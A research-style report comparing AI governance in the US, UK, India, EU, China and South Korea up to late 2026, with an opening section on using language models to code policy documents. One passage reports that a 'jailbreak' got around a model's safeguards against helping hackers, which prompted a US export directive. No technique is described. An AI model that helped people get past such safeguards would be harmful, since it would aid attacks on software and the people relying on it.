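Hand coding is slow, which is one reason the studies above cover dozens of documents and not thousands. Researchers have used software to speed it up for years, at first by weighting words. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of strategies in the Gulf, combined a hand-made codebook with a measure called TF-IDF, which multiplies how often a word occurs in a document (term frequency) by how rare it is across all the documents (inverse document frequency). A word that every strategy uses gets little or no weight, so the measure is good at finding what is distinctive about each text. But the study included terms wherever they occurred, so the word counts do not distinguish statements of what a government should do from titles and descriptions.

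Large language models can, because they take account of the whole passage. But they tend to apply categories more broadly than people do, a mistake that matters a great deal for counts. *Introducing HALC* (2025) tested models on political texts that people had already coded for references to migration. The models often marked general passages about national values, diversity or border security, which the human coders had left out under a stricter definition. Agreement was still fairly good. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, one model reached 0.73 to 0.75, compared with 0.68 to 0.74 for the original human coders.

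*From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026), a Finnish study, found the same tendency in policy instruments. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the web texts behind 845 science and innovation policies from six countries. Experts in those countries had already labelled the policies for a survey run by the European Commission and the OECD. The experts had assigned 1,281 instrument labels, about 1.5 per policy, while the model assigned 2,336, about 2.8 per policy. If a researcher used a model like this to repeat the count of AI strategies, a government could appear to have nearly twice as many instruments even though its strategy had not changed.

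Cole and colleagues report 84% to 95% agreement between the model and the experts, but they counted a policy as a match if the two had at least one label in common, so a coder that assigns more labels has more chances to match. On the written summaries of each policy's objectives, 36% had no overlap. The team also had a second copy of GPT-4o check the first one's answers, and two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The model's extra labels are not necessarily wrong, since officials filling in a long survey may have left some out. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are more useful for learning how to test a machine coder than for judging how well current ones perform.

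Newer models do much better on some tasks. *Wording Matters* (2026) used five agents running on GPT-6 Astra to find nine kinds of rule in 694 university policies on AI. Three agents coded the texts, a fourth checked their work and sent back anything that failed, and a fifth settled disagreements. They identified more than 11,000 passages. In a sample checked by the researchers, the agents' F1 score was 97.9%. F1 combines the share of a coder's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the coder found.

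That is an excellent result, but the researchers chose the sample to cover every rule and type of source, not at random. They also judged it too expensive to hand-code a large number of complete policies, so the check is less reliable for passages that the agents missed altogether. A university rule, such as a ban on using AI in an exam, is also easier to recognise than a state's intention to promote self-regulation.

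High agreement can also come from an easy test. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman 2026), the best cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time. Three larger models had set those labels, and Haman kept only the cases on which all three agreed, then checked them personally. This shows that cheap models can replace expensive ones on clear cases, but it is much weaker evidence about ambiguous passages, such as the French ones on banking and platforms, where human coders would probably disagree too.

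Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* uses language models to measure how governments present AI in the original-language texts of strategies from 86 countries between 2017 and 2026. Early results suggest that most strategies present AI in several ways, most often with an emphasis on building capacity. Worries about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology occur mainly in lower-income countries and middle powers. Hand-coded studies of English texts alone would miss some of this variety. Zhumadilov checks the models' output against human judgement but gives no error rate in the summary of these results.

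Anyone with programming skills can now produce a worldwide comparison. *AI Regulation Map* describes a website that automatically scores AI governance in 196 countries and updates the scores every month. Ria, a software engineer in Chile with no background in policy, has published the code and data and asks readers for help, especially with the scoring method. The request is sensible because an automated system will repeat any flaw in its scoring rule across all 196 countries. Better reading would not have fixed Austria's scores, which already came from careful human coders.

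## Self-regulation in practice in the United States, the United Kingdom and India

Commentators often describe the United States, the United Kingdom and India as countries of market-based self-regulation, a phrase that merges two of the four state roles. The coded strategies give this description little support, because the American plan resembled each role only weakly and Djeffal and colleagues' final sample included neither the United Kingdom nor India. The three governments' actions since then are better evidence. If the description is accurate, companies would be writing the rules on AI and checking their own compliance, and the state would do little when a company breaks the rules.

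### Washington from 2023 to early 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than the voluntary commitments of that July by directing the Commerce Department to collect reports, including safety test results, from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These duties were modest, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* finds only two main categories of regulation in the order, covering AI companies and cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025.

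America's AI Action Plan, published that July, kept a small role for the federal government in AI safety. It called for a centre in the Commerce Department to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, so that states with burdensome rules might lose money.

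In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump tried to curb those laws by executive order. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband grants. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so they stayed in force unless a court or Congress displaced them. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* presents the June 2026 order on advanced models as building on the December order.

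Federal policy in these 18 months fits market orientation better than self-regulation. The administration removed duties and tried to stop the states from adding new ones, but it did not ask the industry to write a code in their place. Companies were still subject to federal law. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, used its general powers against misleading claims about AI. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites its cases against DoNotPay and Air AI.

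### The June 2026 order

The US government's position began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave access to organisations it had screened itself (Loring, Lee and colleagues, *Oversight by Invitation*, 2026). The White House then drafted an order under which developers could let the government examine such models before release.

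*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few late calls stopped the first draft of the order after the White House had already invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the Oval Office for a signing ceremony. Trump said the next day that such an order "gets in the way" of the US lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text. The main change cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30.

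Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government may choose together which partners get early access. The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines, and it states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

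Loring and colleagues, lawyers who wrote the day after the signing, thought the scheme gave the government very little and lacked "the ability to say no", which in their view separates oversight from observation. The 30 days run up to a release to trusted partners, a term the order does not define, so a developer has considerable control over when the period starts. The developers most likely to volunteer are those that already test their models carefully.

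Even on this reading, the order does not set up self-regulation, because the government writes the test, sets the threshold and examines the model. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for American industries and so has a stake in the distinction, points out that a voluntary review lets officials and companies exchange information but does not hold a company to any standard. In its view, industry self-regulation needs published standards and someone independent to check compliance.

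### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

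The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. The company argued that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that outside testers, including the US government, had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Neither side is neutral, as they had been fighting since February over military use of the company's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this feud mattered more than the jailbreak.

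The directive's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the directive applied to foreigners of every nationality.

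American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model itself. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology does not count as release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. This reply is not very convincing, because the same rules exempt compiled software, which a determined engineer can also reverse-engineer. A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. The courts may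 therefore never settle the question.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive wrote that the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

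### The licensing dispute

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress analysis that these steps together amount to licensing. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. No law obliged OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back, but the company had just seen a rival lose two products overnight. The Center for American Progress often criticizes Trump, but Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, also calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

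The White House rejects the description. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quotes Sriram Krishnan, the departing AI adviser, who promised that no agency would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would stop any attempt. The legal argument is good, but it is a poor guide to what the government did in practice, because Anthropic complied within hours and the controls ended before any court had ruled.

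A better objection is that much of what makes a licence a licence is missing.

| Feature of a licensing system | The order of 2 June | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply before release | None | OpenAI showed officials its plans and delayed its broad launch at their request |
| Known standard | A classified threshold set by the NSA | The administration did not publish its framework |
| Power to refuse | Disclaimed | Commerce removed two models after release, under a different law |
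| Right of appeal | None | A third party sued, and Anthropic negotiated |

Unlike an applicant for an ordinary licence, Anthropic did not know what to submit and could not challenge a refusal. Without those protections, the system is less like licensing in form but harder on companies. Transformer calls it the worst version of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts after the fact.

"Licensing" is therefore accurate in one narrow sense, because the directive required a licence to export two named models. But the term suggests that the whole system was more orderly than it was. In June and July 2026 the government had an informal veto over the release of the most advanced American models, based on two cases and the threat of a third. The title of Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* refers to case-by-case intervention without clear rules, which seems closer to the facts.

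The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that it would leave out cheaper models that anyone can download. If so, the review applies mainly to companies that sell access to the most expensive systems. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who may read it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

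The secrecy worries people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that officials could make approval depend on what a model is allowed to say. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from another free-market think tank, would instead let standards emerge from the industry's own experience. Anthropic sides with Conner on this point, writing even in its protest against the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process.

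By early December 2026, Congress had not created a regulator with power to block dangerous AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each set one up in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The others are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

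### Four states, four approaches

State legislatures have written most of the American rules that explicitly bind AI companies, though the states disagree about what AI law is for. Loring and colleagues describe state law as the most binding instrument in force because, unlike the June order, it applies without a developer's consent.

| Law | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Consequence of a breach |
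|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Makers and users of AI that helps decide on jobs, loans or housing | Attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Anyone who makes or uses AI for certain banned purposes | Attorney general | 60 days to correct the breach, then up to $200,000 per violation |
| California's SB-53 (2025) | Developers of the largest models | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
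| Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) | Mainly state and local government | Courts | The government may lose the power to apply a restriction |

Colorado's act was the first broad American law on AI and discrimination. It required companies to take reasonable care that their systems did not discriminate, and required employers using such systems to assess their effects. The governor voiced reservations when signing it, and businesses lobbied against it. Trump singled it out for criticism in his December 2025 order. By then the legislature had postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow another session for rewriting it, so the 2024 text is not settled law.

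Texas first considered a bill much like Colorado's but passed a far narrower one. A private company breaks the Texas act only if it intends a listed harm, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging people to hurt themselves. If a hiring program rejected older applicants because its makers never tested it for age bias, the makers could be liable for carelessness under Colorado's original act, but probably not under the Texas act, where an unequal effect does not by itself prove intent. Texas also gives companies a defence if they follow a recognised risk management framework, such as the voluntary one published by the federal standards agency. This is a mild form of co-regulation, because the state rewards companies for adopting a code but does not require them to.

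California's SB-53 makes developers' own safety frameworks enforceable. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who report serious dangers.

Montana's act, by contrast, limits the state government's power to regulate. To restrict the lawful use of computing resources, the state must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that American courts usually reserve for limits on basic rights. The act still includes a small amount of regulation, requiring operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk management policy.

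### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute, but many of its existing laws apply to AI. In the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and a way for people to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. A bank that uses AI to set loan terms therefore answers to the financial regulator, and the maker of a diagnostic program answers to the medicines regulator. The principles are soft law, but the regulators' older powers are hard law and still apply when a company uses AI.

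The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, audited several makers of AI hiring tools and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. The companies had agreed to the audits, but the office can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for serious breaches.

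Other regulators have comparable powers. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom acted under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law covering online platforms in general, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

The arrangement is weakest for the companies that build the most advanced models, because no existing regulator is responsible for general-purpose models themselves. For these models, Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and Anthropic names it among those who tested Fable's safeguards. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop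 a launch, so if a developer refuses access, the government can do little more than object. This part of British policy comes close to self-regulation, although the state does some of the checking.

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising to change this. Its legislative plans, set out in the King's Speech that month, included placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the plan and had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed his own bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

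Meanwhile, Parliament loosened one existing rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate important decisions about people in more situations than before, provided they tell the people affected and give them a way to challenge the result.

### India

For two weeks in 2024, India came closer than Britain to requiring a licence. In late February, Google's chatbot Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered the government. In an advisory on 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told large online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. It also told them to report on their compliance within 15 days.

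The word "unreliable" could have covered every large language model, since they all make mistakes. Founders and investors protested that small companies could not wait for officials to approve each product. A minister replied on social media that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, though this was not clear from the text. It was also doubtful that the ministry could impose such a duty through an advisory, which is not a rule made under a statute.

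On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the requirement for permission. Platforms still had to label unreliable models and warn users that the output might be wrong. The Indian government withdrew its open demand for prior approval before enforcing it, whereas the American government disclaimed any such power and then used something close to it.

The ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) take a much lighter approach. They set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. They recommend voluntary measures for companies, such as transparency reports and ways for users to complain. A new group of senior officials would coordinate policy with help from an expert committee and an AI safety institute, while existing regulators would enforce existing law. A company that ignores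 the guidelines faces no penalty unless it also breaks some other rule.

India's government has been much stricter about AI-generated content. In February 2026 it amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on realistic synthetic images, video and audio. Large platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. When a court or the government orders a platform to remove unlawful content, the platform now has three hours to comply, down from 36. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

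The state writes and enforces these binding rules, which leave companies little time to question an order. They protect people from deepfakes but also give officials more control over what circulates online. India therefore largely trusts AI developers to regulate themselves but hardly trusts online platforms to do so, even when the same company is both.

### How far the label fits

Of the three countries' policies, India's policy towards model developers in late 2026 best fits the term "self-regulation", though its policy towards platforms hardly fits. The term applies to Britain only where regulators lack powers, mainly in the development of general-purpose models. The US federal government was strongly market-oriented until June 2026, when it began to control the releases it cared about most. Companies do write their own safety frameworks, but few independent bodies have the power to hold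 them to those frameworks. Much of what people call self-regulation would be more accurately described as "limited AI-specific regulation".

Federalism makes a single label even less useful. A large developer in California has had to comply with a state law on its safety framework while federal officials decided informally whether it could release a model. The same federal government was threatening to sue states for regulating too much. An average of these policies would not describe any of them. India is also a federation, but its central government writes the main rules for online platforms, so a single national label leaves out less there. How useful a label is depends on which level of government holds the relevant power and whether the levels use it differently.

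Researchers can miss the change in American policy even when a tracker records every step, because the steps can be filed under different categories. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Executive Order* places the voluntary order of 2 June under design and testing standards. Its *United States government adopted export control directive* places the directive of 12 June under international trade, as an export ban. Both choices are reasonable, but a researcher who searched only for testing standards would find the order, which disclaims licensing, and miss the directive, which took two models off the market.

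## State-led regulation in practice in the European Union, China, South Korea and Japan

The opposite of market-based self-regulation is usually called state-led ethical regulation. Commentators apply the phrase to the European Union and China, and sometimes to South Korea and Japan, which both passed AI statutes in the past two years. If the phrase is accurate, public authorities in all four write the rules, check whether companies comply and penalise those that do not.

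### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI according to its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes four levels of risk, from banned uses to uses that the act leaves unregulated. For example, the act bans employers from using software to infer workers' emotions, but classes the same software as high-risk when a shop uses it on customers. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules because people can use them for many purposes.

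| Group | Examples | Main rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, "nudification" apps | Banned | Eight bans apply since February 2025, a ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| High risk | CV-sorting software, exam scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, records, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, image generators | Tell users, mark synthetic content | Applies since August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for older generators |
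| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No special duties | – |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation, a copyright policy, risk assessment for the most capable models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The high-risk rules, the largest part of the act, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had not set up their authorities in time.

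Many systems will remain exempt after the new date, because a company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

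The omnibus also loosened some duties. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now need only take measures to support their learning. Industrial machinery moves to a separate machinery law, which the Commission must supplement with equivalent requirements. But the omnibus also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The maker of an ordinary image generator breaks this ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has not taken reasonable precautions.

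Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act overregulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". That fairly describes the high-risk requirements, which remain mostly as they were. But because of the delay, job applicants rejected by biased software will have to rely on data protection and equality law for 16 more months.

### How the EU relies on industry

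Under the high-risk rules, a company that sells software for sorting CVs, for example, will have to identify and reduce the software's risks, examine its training data, keep technical records and let people oversee the results. It will then check its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the product in an EU database. No outside body has to approve the software before it goes on sale. Among the sensitive uses listed in the act, the scheme for outside assessors currently covers only biometric systems, such as face recognition. Makers of regulated products such as medical devices may also need an outside assessor, but the European Union's amendments confirm that adding AI does not by itself create this requirement if the product law allows another route.

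The EU's AI Act sets many requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to define what these requirements mean in practice. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies whose committees include many engineers from industry. A company that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as complying with the part of the law that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

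*AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026, describes slow progress on the standards. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The first harmonised standard, on quality management by AI providers, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The delays by these bodies, which have no power to pass laws, contributed to the Act's postponement.

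The Commission has not yet asked for standards for general-purpose models and instead points developers to its code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework for serious risks, decides what level of risk it will accept, tests its models against that level and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

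If the Commission judges the code adequate, a developer can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the code gives no presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

These arrangements are a form of co-regulation, in which legislators set the aims, private committees or companies supply much of the detail, and public authorities can punish failures to comply. The EU system is "state-led" in its aims and sanctions, but the term overstates how much officials do between setting the aims and enforcing them.

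The EU AI Act's maximum fines are severe. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives the maximum for a banned practice as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million. Compliance is much cheaper, at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to a Commission estimate that Mills also reports.

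National authorities enforce most of the act, but the omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Its inspectors may enter a company's offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office may accept and make binding. This too is co-regulation, since the company proposes the remedy and can be fined for not carrying it out. The AI Office has to publish such decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce its fines.

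### What Italy adds

Because the AI Act binds member states directly, a national AI law has to fill gaps or cover subjects the act leaves to governments. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 does both. It took effect in October 2025 and states that it creates no duties for AI systems and models beyond those in the act.

Much of the law concerns professions and courts. Lawyers and accountants may use AI only to support work that remains mainly human, and they must tell clients about it. Judges must make every decision on the facts, the evidence and the interpretation of the law themselves. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. The law also made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause harm by spreading deepfakes without the victim's consent. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent crime because it relies on fines. The law allows up to €1 billion of public investment in AI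 and related companies.

Italy gave the main tasks of enforcing the AI Act to its agencies for digital administration and cybersecurity, both of which answer to the government. This is efficient because the agencies already have technical staff, but it is awkward when the government itself uses a risky system. Italy's independent data protection authority keeps its existing powers over personal data.

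### China's agency measures

China has no general AI statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes most of the rules as agency measures, usually together with other ministries. These measures bind companies without a vote in the legislature, and the penalties mostly come from older statutes on cybersecurity and data, so the agencies can act quickly. Between March 2022 and September 2025, separate measures took effect for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for synthetic content.

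In China, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it within ten working days of offering the service. The company reports the algorithm's type and use, and submits a safety assessment it has written itself. The rules also let people switch off personalised recommendations, and they bar shopping sites from using data on customers' habits to charge some of them unreasonably more. Delivery platforms must protect couriers' pay and rest when algorithms assign orders.

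Generative AI services face a stricter procedure. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a provider must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service able to influence opinion. The provider first tests its own model. A 2024 technical guideline calls for at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. It must also answer nearly all of another set, so that it does not simply avoid every sensitive subject. The regulator's provincial office then examines the documents and tries the model before sending the case to Beijing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

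Chinese officials call this procedure "filing", but it is closer to a licence than the American interventions of June 2026 were. A provider has to apply before launch, knows roughly what test it must pass, and cannot legally open its service to the public if it fails. Models for research or a company's internal use are exempt.

The 31 risks listed in the guideline also show which values the state protects. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include subverting state power, damaging the country's image and promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination, seven concern personal rights such as privacy and reputation, and the rest cover commercial wrongs and unreliable answers. A European regulator could accept most of this list, but the political risks, which come first, are broad enough to cover criticism of the government.

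China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require a label that people can see or hear on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could confuse the public. The file's metadata must also identify the content as synthetic and name the service that made it. Online platforms check uploads and mark a file as generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform's own software finds traces of AI. The labels help people recognise fraud. They could also help officials trace an unwelcome satirical video to the service that made it, and perhaps to its user, since Chinese online services generally have to verify their users' identities.

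Companies that break these rules can lose access to the market, which many would fear more than a fine. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and small programs inside other apps, and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. The figures combine fraud, sexual images and political material, so they indicate the scale of enforcement but not its purpose.

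China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. It provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, as well as ethical norms and risk monitoring. It also raises the maximum fine for security failures to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million). The trial measures on ethics review followed in April. In December 2025, the regulator had published draft rules on chatbots that imitate human companions. The draft proposed reminders after two hours of continuous use and human intervention when a user threatens suicide.

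The Chinese state also invests heavily in the AI industry it regulates. In early 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, and in August its "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. This combination of investment and regulation fits the high scores that Djeffal and colleagues gave China's earlier plan for both the entrepreneurial and the regulatory roles of the state. It also creates a conflict of interest, because officials who want Chinese models to succeed decide how strictly to test them.

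### South Korea's first year

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, ranks the country behind the EU, while Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* calls it the first country to enforce such a law. The second description has some merit even apart from the question of whether the EU counts as a country, because Korea's duties for sensitive uses of AI formally began almost two years before the EU's will begin.

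The act both promotes and regulates AI. Seventeen of its articles concern the development of AI technology and industry, and ten concern ethics and trust, according to the list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). Its "high-impact" category is much like the EU's high-risk one, according to CSET's English translation of the opening articles, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The category includes hiring, loans, medical devices, pupil assessment, biometric data in criminal investigations and decisions by public bodies that affect citizens.

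Under South Korea's act, companies have to tell people when a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and label generated content. Providers of high-impact systems need a plan for managing risk, human supervision and a way to explain results. They are only expected to make an effort to assess effects on basic rights beforehand. Large foreign providers have to appoint a representative in the country.

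South Korea applies extra safety duties only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked order. The EU also applies a computing threshold to general-purpose models, ten times lower than Korea's. Both also regulate by use, which Korea does through its high-impact list. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* therefore overstates the contrast when it describes Korea's threshold as a key difference from the EU, which it says looks at how people use AI.

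South Korea's law differs from the EU's mainly in its penalties. Its largest administrative fine is 30 million won, about US$20,400, while the EU's maximum is more than a thousand times higher. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, defying a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine. A company can also be fined for failing to tell users about AI. But if it sells hiring software without managing the risks, the ministry must first investigate and order a correction, and can fine the company only if it ignores the order.

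The government announced a grace period of at least one year for even these small fines and, according to Yoo, for investigations as well. Digital Today reports exceptions for deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation. In IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critic quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The article calls the grace period "multi-year", although the official minimum is one year. In early December 2026, the earliest date it could end was still more than a month away.

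Before South Korea's AI act took effect, Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" while industry said it would hurt competitiveness. The groups had the stronger case for 2026, since a company could ignore most of the duties without risking a fine. Industry's complaint makes more sense as one about uncertainty. Six months after the act took effect, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that companies were still raising problems with the criteria for high-impact AI. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported that Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to companies that have to comply, thinks Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment could be a reference for other countries.

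The act was also changing quickly. Amendments in force since 21 July 2026 direct public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine more amending bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would classify software that assigns work to employees as high-impact. A third would loosen the act by dropping the labelling duty when AI only helps with simple editing, such as colour correction. In September, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, a study group on reforming the act began drafting its proposals as legal text.

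### Japan's act without penalties

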